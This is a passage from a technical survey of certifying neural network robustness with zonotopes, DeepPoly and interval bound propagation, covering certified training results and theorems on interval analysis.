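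DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast as Fast-Lin, probably because a zonotope needs extra columns only for unstable neurons. DeepZ's running time rose with ε as more neurons became unstable. Fast-Lin was also more limited at the time, as it handled only fully connected ReLU networks and ignored rounding errors. A third method, based on duality in optimisation, reached the ten-minute time limit on every problem.

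### Large networks

Singh and colleagues then ran a parallel version of DeepZ on much larger networks. The table shows its results on convolutional networks and on Skip, which runs two convolutional networks side by side and combines their outputs. Each row covers the first 100 test images of its dataset.

| Dataset | Network | Units | ε | Proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
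| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST | Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

All of these networks were trained with DiffAI, which uses the same kind of shapes as the verifier and so produces networks that are easier to certify. The 97% therefore reflects the training as much as DeepZ's precision. Networks trained against attacks or in the ordinary way were harder to certify. On a fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 units, trained against attacks of strength 0.3, DeepZ proved 95% of the properties at ε = 0.04. For fully connected ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, training against attacks made little difference to what DeepZ could prove.

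As in the AI2 study, Singh and colleagues don't report attacks on the images they failed to certify, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 63% at ε = 0.3 are vulnerable. They also tested no networks with max pooling.

Results for sigmoid and tanh varied more. DeepZ proved 74% of the properties at ε = 0.03 on both the sigmoid and the tanh version of the 3,010-unit MNIST network. On a convolutional network with 4,804 units at ε = 0.1, it proved 82% with sigmoid and only 33% with tanh. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, it proved 82% with sigmoid and 46% with tanh. The text gives the radius for these as 0.012, but the plotted radii stop at 0.0012, so this looks like a misprint. Tanh flattens faster than sigmoid. At an input of 2, its slope is 7% of its maximum, compared with 42% for sigmoid. DeepZ's rule uses the slope at the ends of the range, so it loses a tanh neuron's connection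 to its input sooner, which may explain part of the gap.

### How slack builds up

Every unstable ReLU adds one noise symbol and loosens the approximation, which can make otherwise stable neurons in later layers unstable.

The diamond example, in which s = e1 + e2 and t = e1 − e2 both range over [−2, 2], shows how this happens. DeepZ turns them into

0.5 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2 + 0.5η1 and 0.5 + 0.5e1 − 0.5e2 + 0.5η2.

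A neuron in the next layer that adds the two receives 1 + e1 + 0.5η1 + 0.5η2, which ranges over [−1, 3]. The true range is [0, 2]. The upper bound of 3 is tighter than the 4 from the neuron-by-neuron join, but the lower bound is now negative. DeepZ therefore treats this neuron as unstable, although its input is never negative, and adds another symbol and another strip, 0.75 tall.

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, measured how depth affects zonotope bounds on small networks. They propose building a network as the difference of two parts that never decrease when an input grows, so that two ordinary runs are enough to bound it. For comparison, they also trained unconstrained networks to imitate a wavy function of one input and bounded these with zonotopes from the CORA toolbox. In a single pass, the zonotope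 bounds were 8% wider than the sampled output range at two layers, 14% at four and 38% at eight.

The method broke down when a network was applied repeatedly. The network predicted the water levels in two connected tanks a few seconds ahead, and the output zonotope of one step became the input of the next. Each depth was tested in 60 runs. With three layers, every zonotope stayed finite, though it grew from 1.3 to 4.3 times the sampled size over 33 steps. With eight layers, the median size passed one million after 11 steps and reached about 3 × 10^37 after 30, while the real set of water levels was shrinking. The runs varied widely, with 19 of the 60 staying below a size of 10 and 41 exceeding 1,000. This fits a feedback process in which a zonotope grows faster once it is wide enough to make many neurons unstable.

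CORA merges symbols after each time step to keep their number manageable, which could have caused part of the divergence. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore repeated the test with up to ten times as many symbols. The zonotopes were about a tenth of the size after 20 steps, but they became 100 times too wide at the same step as before, so the merging doesn't explain the divergence. This result applies to long chains of steps, and one pass through an eight-layer classifier is a much milder test.

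They also report that zonotope bounds were 360 times too wide on a network with 100 inputs, compared with 1.8 times on one with 20. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in their appendix they mark the networks with 50 and 100 inputs as poor fits to their target function and exclude such cases from comparisons.

### Rounding errors

The slope u/(u − l) in DeepZ's rule often has no exact floating-point representation. For l = −2 and u = 1 it is 1/3, which a computer has to round.

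DeepZ stores every coefficient as an interval instead of a single number. It rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval for 1/3 runs from the nearest floating-point number below it to the nearest one above. Later calculations use interval arithmetic on these coefficients. DeepZ also adds small error terms because the result of floating-point addition can depend on the order of the additions.

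Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed what can happen to verifiers without such precautions. Their main target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to a commercial optimisation solver. They attacked it in three steps:

1. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. A further change in brightness of less than a ten-millionth would have made the proof fail.
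2. They asked MIPVerify for the input in the region that came closest to being misclassified.
3. They added tiny random changes to that input until rounding errors in the real network tipped it over to the wrong label.

They tried this on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five ways of computing the convolutions, and found a misclassified input inside a certified region in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast convolution method for graphics processors accounted for 32 of the 82, while another method on the same processor accounted for only 8.

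Incomplete verifiers have some accidental protection against rounding errors, because their loose bounds leave a safety margin. CROWN, a successor to Fast-Lin that ignores rounding, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the 32 dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard still defeated it with a network built for the purpose. CROWN merges layers whose ReLUs are always active into a single matrix, and the merged weights round differently from the original layers. They credit DeepZ with tracking rounding, but point out that its guarantee assumes the network computes each weighted sum directly. A faster convolution algorithm or lower-precision hardware can break the guarantee.

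Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested this weakness on DeepZ. They distinguish bounding the ideal network, which computes with real numbers, from bounding the deployed one, whose result depends on its precision and the order in which it adds numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53. If a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53, the result is 512. If it adds 2^53 first, then the ones, then −2^53, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Parallel hardware may add in either order, and the order can change between runs.

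They prove that interval analysis covers the deployed result if it adds the numbers in the same order, and with the same precision and rounding, as the deployed computation. This guarantee does not hold if the order is unknown. For a plain sum of constants, zonotope analysis reduces to a slightly wider interval analysis, so the same limit applies to DeepZ.

Szász and colleagues hid detector neurons like this one in an MNIST classifier with an accuracy of 98.11%. When a particular precision or order of addition triggers a detector, the network gives wrong answers and its accuracy falls to 0.11%. They then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of them.

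| Hidden trigger | DeepZ | All ten configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Different precision | failed | none passed |
| Order of addition, easy to cover | passed | all passed |
| Order of addition, harder | passed | 4 passed |
| Order of addition, hardest | failed | none passed |

Szász and colleagues attribute the passes on the harder version to luck, such as wider intervals that happened to include the bad result. The claim that DeepZ is sound for floating-point arithmetic is therefore too strong. DeepZ accounts for its own rounding and correctly bounds what the network would output in exact arithmetic, but its bounds do not cover every way of running the network in floating point.

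These networks were sabotaged, so the test shows a danger from untrusted suppliers more than from ordinary training. The hardest trigger also never activated in any of the eight software and hardware settings Szász and colleagues tried. They offer no verifier that solves the problem, and they suspect finding the worst order of addition is NP-hard.

To avoid this problem, Jia and Rinard recommend making the rounding part of the network. A quantized network stores its weights and intermediate values as integers with a few bits each, so its arithmetic can be the same on every machine. However, its outputs can differ from the original network's. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* bounds this difference by passing one zonotope through each network and subtracting the results. It uses DeepZ's ReLU rule for the original network. In the quantized network, each neuron rounds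 its value to a whole number and then limits it to a fixed range. A single rule covers both operations, so each neuron adds one noise symbol instead of two. Where only rounding matters, the rule is y = x + 0.5η, where η is the new noise symbol.

The tests used ten of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks at three levels of precision and compared plain zonotopes with two slower methods. Constrained zonotopes add the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x at each unstable ReLU, which trims DeepZ's parallelogram to the triangle. The other method, from the tool QEBVerif, uses symbolic bounds to track the difference between the networks. The table gives the average width of the bounds on the quantization error.

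| Input radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13/256 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 26/256 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |
| Average time | 0.002 s | 0.382 s | 0.564 s |

The time row averages all the tests, including those at a fifth radius, 19/256. Plain zonotopes were almost 300 times as fast as QEBVerif and had tighter bounds at the two smallest radii. But their bounds became 480 times as wide when the radius grew about ninefold. At the radius of 19/256, changing the precision from 6 to 10 bits altered the zonotope bounds by less than 0.3%, so their width came much more from slack introduced at the activation functions than from any real effect of quantization.

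### From zonotopes to DeepPoly

Some of this slack comes from the zonotope format, because one expression with one new symbol forces the upper and lower sides of the enclosure to have the same slope. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, removed this restriction with DeepPoly, which stores a linear upper bound, a linear lower bound and an interval for each neuron. At an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the same line as in DeepZ, but the lower bound is either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, whichever leaves the smaller area. To bound a neuron, DeepPoly substitutes these bounds backwards until only the inputs remain. In the diamond example this gives the sum a range of [0, 3] instead of [−1, 3], so the next ReLU is stable and loses no precision. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons at ε = 0.01, DeepPoly proved 69% of the properties and DeepZ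 46%. On a tanh network at ε = 0.015, the figures were 94% and 1%. DeepZ kept some advantages on convolutional networks, whose weight matrices are mostly zeros. On ConvBig at ε = 0.1, both methods proved 97% of the properties, but DeepZ took 5 seconds and DeepPoly took 50. On a small network trained with DiffAI, DeepZ proved slightly more properties at radii up to 0.1. DeepPoly can't prove the running example either, because the proof fails at the upper line, which is the same in both methods.

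## Training networks that these analyses can certify

In 2018, researchers began to run these analyses during training as well as after it. Training then adjusts the weights until the analysis succeeds, so that it can certify the finished network even with a loose shape.

### A loss for the whole region

Training changes a network's weights to reduce a loss. For a classifier this is usually the cross-entropy, which is close to 0 when the network gives the right label a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls. To train for robustness, we would replace the loss at an image x with the largest loss in the robustness region X around it,

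max ℓ(N(x′), y) over all x′ in X,

where y is the right label. Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so training methods approximate it.

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because it can miss the worst input. Adversarial training, which produced the MMSTV network in the AI2 study, trains on the images that such an attack finds. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an 8 for which 200 steps of projected gradient descent with ten random restarts found no misclassified variant at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found one that the network classifies as a 2.

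A shape gives an upper bound on the maximum loss over a region. A box analysis gives every output a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound for the right label and the upper bounds for all the others form a list of scores, ẑ. The loss at ẑ is at least as large as the loss anywhere in the region. If the right label still has the highest score in ẑ, the box analysis has certified the image. The box rules use only sums, products, absolute values and maxima, so gradient descent can train the weights on the loss at ẑ as it does in ordinary training.

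A small example shows why training on the box bounds makes them tighter. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let two hidden neurons both compute x + 2, and let the output be a times the first plus b times the second. The output depends only on the sum a + b, but its box has centre 2(a + b) and radius |a| + |b|. With a = 2 and b = −1, the output is x + 2 and the box is [−1, 5]. With a = b = 0.5, the output is still x + 2, but the box is [1, 3], which is exact. The ordinary training loss is the same for both pairs of weights, whereas training on the box bounds favours the second.

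### DiffAI and the hybrid zonotope

Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev introduced this approach in 2018 as DiffAI, short for differentiable abstract interpretation. DiffAI adds the worst-case loss over the final shape to the ordinary loss, and it can compute the shape with boxes or hybrid zonotopes.

A hybrid zonotope combines the two domains. It describes neuron i as

x_i = c_i + b_iβ_i + g_i1e1 + … + g_ipep,

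where the noise symbols e1 to ep are shared, as in an ordinary zonotope, and β_i belongs to neuron i alone. All symbols range over [−1, 1]. An affine layer with weights W multiplies the shared coefficients by W, so they can cancel, and the private radii b by |W|, as in the box rule. The error from an unstable ReLU goes into the neuron's private radius. The number of shared symbols therefore never grows, whereas DeepZ adds one for every unstable neuron.

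Two basic ReLU rules apply to an unstable neuron with input range [l, u]. The box rule drops the shared symbols and returns the interval [0, u]. The diagonal rule keeps the whole expression for x and adds the interval [0, −l], which is sound because ReLU(x) − x is 0 for positive x and at most −l for negative x. A third rule, the switch, uses whichever of the two adds less area, which is the box rule when u is smaller than −l. A fourth takes a weighted average of the first two.

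On the running example, where the unstable neuron has the range [−2, 2], the lower bound on y2 − y1 is −1 with the box rule, −2 with the diagonal rule and −0.5 with DeepZ. DiffAI thus accepts less precise rules and relies on training to make up for them. This worked on networks much larger than exact methods could handle. For example, the MNIST network with 88,500 units on which DeepZ reached 97% had been trained with DiffAI.

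### Interval bound propagation

A few months later, Gowal and colleagues argued that the shared symbols were unnecessary. Their method, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses only boxes. It differs from DiffAI's box training in its loss function and in subtracting the last layer's weights before bounding the output differences. The loss is

L = κ·ℓ(N(x), y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ, y),

where κ sets the weight of ordinary accuracy against the worst case. Training starts with κ = 1 and lowers it gradually to 1/2. The radius ε also starts at 0 and rises slowly to its target. In an untrained network the boxes are usually far too wide, so starting at the full radius gives the weights little useful direction, and Gowal and colleagues found the gradual increase of ε to be necessary. The target can also be larger than the radius used in testing, which often improved the results.

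IBP is also fast. On the smallest MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues used, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training, and two minutes with a method by Eric Wong, Zico Kolter and others that uses tighter bounds. IBP's speed allowed Gowal and colleagues to try many more settings and to train a network with 230,000 hidden units, which was too large for Wong's method.

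The standard measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that every input in the region gets the same label. The table lists the best earlier result for a single network and two figures for the IBP networks, one from box bounds alone and one from a complete solver. Images that the solver could not settle within ten minutes went to a faster approximate method, and any still unsettled counted as failures.

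| Dataset and radius | Best earlier result | IBP, boxes alone | IBP, solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.3% | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 80.7% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.8% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

At the two larger radii, the boxes alone certified almost every image that the solver could, because training had adapted the networks to the box analysis. At the smaller radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the boxes were less precise and certified 44.1% of the images, compared with 50.0% for the solver. This was the only setting where Wong's method did better than IBP.

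IBP training lowered accuracy on unaltered images. On a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes, the IBP network labelled 16.0% of them correctly, compared with 51.2% after ordinary training. Its certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 was 6.1%. This was the first meaningful guarantee on ImageNet, where a constant answer scores 0.1%, but the network was too inaccurate for almost any practical use.

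### Why looser bounds train better networks

IBP's success was puzzling because boxes are so imprecise on ordinary networks. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues compared five methods on a convolutional MNIST network. They measured how tight each method was on a normally trained network, using the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. They then trained a new network with each method and certified it with the same method at ε = 0.3.

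| Bounds | Tightness before certified training | Certified accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid zonotope, box rule | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

CROWN-IBP uses boxes for every layer except the last, where it substitutes linear bounds backwards as DeepPoly does. In tests on six combinations of dataset and network, IBP came first on five. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached 29.0% and DeepZ 22.8%, while DeepPoly ran out of memory.

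With a perfect training algorithm, a method that is always at least as tight as another could not score lower. The tighter method certifies at least the same images with the weights that give the looser method its best score, so its own best score must be at least as high. The hybrid zonotope is always at least as tight as the box, yet it scored lower, so gradient descent must have failed to find its best weights. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss.

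Some tight bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. For example, a network with an input x between −1 and 1 and a single adjustable weight w might compute r = ReLU(x + w) and output r + 1. When w is between −1 and 1, the ReLU's input has the range [w − 1, w + 1], so the neuron is unstable and the true minimum of the output is 1.

DeepPoly uses the lower bound r ≥ 0 when w is at most 0, which gives the correct minimum of 1. Once w is above 0, it switches to r ≥ x + w, and the bound on the output becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w passes 0, although the network hardly changes. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect this drop.

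With the box rule, the hybrid zonotope's bounds can jump when a neuron becomes stable. Suppose the network computes r twice and subtracts one copy from the other, so the output is always 0. While the neuron is unstable, the rule gives each copy its own interval [0, 1 + w], so the lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 the neuron becomes stable, the copies share their symbols again, and the bound jumps to 0. Plain boxes give −2 on both sides of w = 1, which is worse but continuous. DeepZ has no jumps either, because its slope u/(u − l) approaches 1 as l approaches 0, and 0 as u approaches 0, which matches the rules for stable neurons.

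**Sensitivity.** DeepZ's bounds can be hard to optimize because they depend on the weights in a more complicated way than box (IBP) bounds do. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ in some direction, the box bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ's slope is a ratio of two bounds, so its output bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ, and every further layer can raise their degree. For a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues allows a degree of up to 60,000. This is a worst case, but a function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. They show an example in which DeepZ's bound is tighter than IBP's for every δ, yet gradient descent on the DeepZ bound stops at a poor local optimum and IBP reaches a better value.

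The explanation fits the broad pattern but not the ranking of CROWN-IBP and DeepZ. CROWN-IBP is discontinuous and sensitive, while DeepZ is only sensitive, yet CROWN-IBP trained the better network in all six tests. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much each property matters, because this may vary with the network and dataset.

They also tested continuity more directly by deliberately loosening IBP. One version widens every interval by ω at both ends before each ReLU. Another widens each end by an amount that varies between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern, with a chosen number of teeth per unit. The sawtooth version is never looser than the constant one, but the amount it adds jumps at every tooth. The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST, averaged over four runs.

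| Widening | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 | ω = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 82.0% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| Sawtooth, 1 tooth per unit | 83.1% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Sawtooth, 1,000 teeth per unit | 81.9% | 57.0% | 11.3% |

A few jumps did no harm, and the slightly tighter bounds helped. With 1,000 teeth per unit, the score fell to about that of a network that gives every image the same label. The jumps may not be the only cause, because the sawtooth also has very steep sides. With ω = 1 and 1,000 teeth, the gradient at each ReLU is about 1,000 times too large.

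Repairing the tight methods was difficult. Always using y ≥ x as DeepPoly's lower bound removes its switch but creates a new jump where u reaches 0. Extending the same bound to neurons that are always inactive removes that jump too, but makes the bounds much looser. Both versions trained worse networks than the original, and none of the modified methods Jovanović and colleagues tried did better than IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses the same problem by smoothing the loss instead of changing the bounds. The leading methods in 2026 still train on boxes.

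### Mixing boxes with attacks

IBP training costs so much ordinary accuracy partly because the box loss overestimates the worst case. To reduce it, training shrinks weights and switches off neurons that the network could have used. Newer methods therefore train on a loss between the attack's underestimate and the box's overestimate. SABR (2023) runs a box analysis on a small region around the input that an attack finds, instead of on the whole region. MTL-IBP (2024) uses a weighted average of the two losses,

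α·(box loss) + (1 − α)·(attack loss).

Such a loss no longer bounds the worst case, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The final certificate is still sound because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

The best mixture of attack and box losses depends on the radius. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) gave the box loss in MTL-IBP a weight of 0.5 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.004 at 2/255. A network trained mostly on attacks is harder to verify. For one MTL-IBP network at 2/255, CROWN's linear bounds certified 51.4% of the images and a complete verifier certified 63.2%. At 8/255 the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%.

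### How much the newer methods gain

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that published results exaggerate the progress made since IBP. Each method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report a single hand-tuned combination. They instead ran an automatic search of 300 training runs for each method and benchmark. They kept every network that no other run beat on both measures, then verified a selection of these with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

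On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the newer methods were clearly better. An IBP network reached 69.2% ordinary and 56.0% certified accuracy, and an MTL-IBP network reached 79.9% and 64.5%. At 8/255 the difference was small. IBP with good settings reached 35.4% certified accuracy, about the same as MTL-IBP, and its ordinary accuracy was only about three points lower. Some of IBP's gain over earlier reports came from restoring the gradual shift from the ordinary to the worst-case loss, which later work had dropped.

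The published figures are also somewhat too high. Researchers commonly use the test images to choose their settings, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same so that their results would be comparable. When they repeated the search on images held back from training, the resulting networks did worse on the test images in nearly every case. Results also varied between training runs with the same settings, with a standard deviation of up to half a percentage point. Many improvements that papers report at 8/255 are smaller than that.

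Verification takes a lot of computing time. Checking the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours in total. A limit of 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours, and the comparison between methods came out the same.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones and hold up better against attacks, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. Two methods from 2026 use distillation, with such a network as the teacher for a student network of the same architecture. The student also trains on box bounds.

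De Palma's method, CC-Dist, makes the student imitate the teacher's internal values just before the last layer. The student's loss includes the squared distance between its values and the teacher's, evaluated on a mixture of an attacked input and the box bounds. The table compares one teacher with its student on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The certified figures cover the first 500 test images.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
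|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The student loses 23 points of ordinary accuracy in exchange for its certificates. Its certified accuracy is only one point below its accuracy under attack, so a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most about one point. Any large improvement at this radius has to come from better training.

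Over six runs, distillation raised the student's ordinary accuracy from 54.1% to 55.2%, but the change in certified accuracy, from 34.9% to 35.1%, was well within the margin of error. The gains were larger at 2/255, where ordinary accuracy rose from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. De Palma verified the networks with OVAL, a complete verifier that splits unstable neurons and uses bounds like those of α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 600 seconds per image.

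AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, instead trains the student to give the same probabilities on an attacked image that the teacher gives on the original. A separate term contains the ordinary IBP loss. Melis and colleagues argue that imitating the teacher gives a gentler target than adversarial training, whose loss keeps falling however far the right label's score rises above the others. With a teacher, the target gap between scores is finite. If the teacher gives two labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the student's scores for them should differ by log 3, or about 1.1.

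Melis and colleagues also trained networks with both methods, using the same teacher, and certified them with α,β-CROWN. At 8/255, α,β-CROWN certified 35.6% of the images for AD-CERT and 34.6% for CC-Dist, though CC-Dist had slightly higher ordinary accuracy. At 2/255, it certified 65.2% for AD-CERT and 59.8% for CC-Dist. However, CC-Dist reached 64.6% at 2/255 in De Palma's tests with a different teacher, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

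### The best results at 8/255

The table lists the strongest results on CIFAR-10 when every colour value may change by up to 8/255. The results for the first four methods are for one of the networks from the 2026 search.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% | α,β-CROWN |
| CROWN-IBP | 52.47% | 34.41% | α,β-CROWN |
| SABR | 56.06% | 34.26% | α,β-CROWN |
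| MTL-IBP | 54.18% | 35.27% | α,β-CROWN |
| CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% | OVAL |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | α,β-CROWN |
| SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | not needed |

Among ReLU networks, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy and SABR has the highest ordinary accuracy. The 2018 IBP network had a certified accuracy of 32.0%, and the best certified accuracy has risen by less than four percentage points in the eight years since.

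SortNet, which isn't a ReLU network, has the best certified accuracy of all. Its architecture is 1-Lipschitz, so no output can change by more than the largest change to any input value. If the right label leads every other label by more than 2ε, no change of up to ε can alter the prediction, and one ordinary run of the network is enough to check this. At the smaller radius of 2/255, however, SortNet certifies 56.9% of the images and AD-CERT 65.1%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255, and suggests also trying distillation on 1-Lipschitz networks.

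## What interval analysis can and cannot prove in principle

After eight years of work on training with box bounds, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 is still only about 35% for ReLU networks. Either boxes are too crude for the task, or suitable networks exist and training fails to find them. Several theorems address this question, but most concern whether a suitable network exists and offer no practical way to find it.

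### One function, two networks

Box bounds depend on how a network computes its function as well as on the function. Take the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two small ReLU networks compute it:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, the true outputs of both networks fill [0, 1]. Interval analysis gives [−1, 2] for the first network, where x occurs twice, and exactly [0, 1] for the second, where x occurs once.

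Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, use a similar pair to introduce their theorem. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ be any positive tolerance. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in that set,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f over B, and n#(B) is the interval that box analysis computes for n. The same network has to work for all boxes at once. If B is a single point, the statement reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem of 1989, by which neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

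### How the construction works

Baader and colleagues build the network from horizontal slices of f.

1. Cut the range of f into slices of height δ/2. At each input, a slice contributes 0 if f lies below it, its full height if f lies above it, and something in between if f ends inside it. The minimum of f plus all the slices gives back f.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
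3. For each slice, find the grid rectangles on which f lies above the slice. For each of them, build a bump, a small network that outputs 1 on the rectangle and falls to 0 before the next grid line.
4. Add up the bumps for the slice, cap the sum at 1 and multiply it by δ/2.

The rectangles in step 3 can span any number of grid cells, and the proof depends on this. Suppose a box B covers parts of two neighbouring cells, and the network has a bump for each cell but none for the pair. On B, each bump ranges from 0 to 1, so the lower bound on their sum is 0 even if at least one of them equals 1 at every point of B. A bump for the rectangle made of both cells equals 1 on all of B, and the box rules are enough to prove it.

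Slices well below the minimum of f on a given box contribute exactly their full height, and slices well above the maximum contribute exactly 0. Slices in between can contribute anything from 0 to their full height, which is correct because f crosses them. Only the few slices near the minimum and maximum lose precision. One example uses f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2] with five slices, which corresponds to δ = 1.6. Over [−1, 1], the range of f is [−2, 2] and the box analysis gives [−2, 1.2]. This interval is shorter than the range of f because the network only approximates f, but it still contains everything the network outputs.

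The network is far too large to build for images. With m inputs, one bump needs 10m − 3 ReLUs, or 7,837 for an MNIST image. Even a grid that cuts each pixel's range in half has 3^784 rectangles, about 10^374, and each slice may need a bump for a large share of these rectangles.

### What the theorem means for training

Suppose a network is accurate and a complete verifier can prove it robust on many images. According to Baader and colleagues, there is then another, equally accurate network on which interval analysis with plain boxes can prove as much as the complete verifier proved on the first. If training with boxes doesn't find that network, either the chosen architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

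One has to apply the theorem to the margins between label scores, because the exact ranges of two scores can overlap even if the same label always has the highest score. The tolerance δ must also be smaller than the smallest margin in the regions.

The theorem does not directly help with a network that someone has already trained, because it guarantees tight boxes only for a different network. The trained network's boxes may be very loose.

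### Other activations, and the difficulty of conversion

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to squashable activation functions. A function is squashable if it never decreases and levels off on both sides, as sigmoid and tanh do, or if copies of it can be combined into a function with that shape. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays there.

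A function that levels off at 0 on the left and 1 on the right becomes almost a step if you multiply its input by a large number. The difference between two shifted steps is close to 1 on an interval and close to 0 away from it. To build a bump over a rectangle, Wang and colleagues add up these differences, one for each input, and apply one more step to test whether every input is inside its interval. With ReLUs, each bump takes 4m + 2 neurons for m inputs. For images, this is less than half as many as in the earlier construction, but the number of bumps is still exponential in m.

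*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* also examines whether networks that interval analysis handles precisely can be constructed efficiently, by way of a simpler problem. Given a network that maps inputs between 0 and 1 to an output between 0 and 1, find the minimum and maximum output to within δ. For δ of at least 1/2 this is trivial, since 1/2 is always close enough to both. For any smaller δ it is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose maximum is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at most 1/2 − δ if none does. Estimating the maximum to within δ would therefore settle whether the formula can be satisfied.

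Unless P = NP, no fast program can convert every trained network into a similar one with tight boxes, because a single interval pass through the result would then solve an NP-hard problem. This limit applies to the worst case, so training can still produce tight boxes on particular data, as IBP does, because it can change the function as well as the way the network computes it.

### Three points that no network fully certifies

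*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves an impossibility result for a data set of three inputs, −2, 0 and 2. A network should give a negative score at −2 and 2 and a positive score at 0. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so regions around them don't overlap if their radius is below 1. For every feedforward ReLU network, whatever its depth, width or layout, there is some radius below 1 at which box analysis cannot prove the right sign around all three points.

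The function 1 − |x| has the right sign everywhere it should. As a network, it is

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For x in [−ε, ε], each ReLU ranges over [0, ε], so the box lower bound is 1 − 2ε, while the true minimum is 1 − ε. Box analysis can therefore prove robustness in the middle region only for radii below 1/2, although the network is robust there for every radius below 1. Around −2 and 2, only one ReLU is active, so the bounds are exact.

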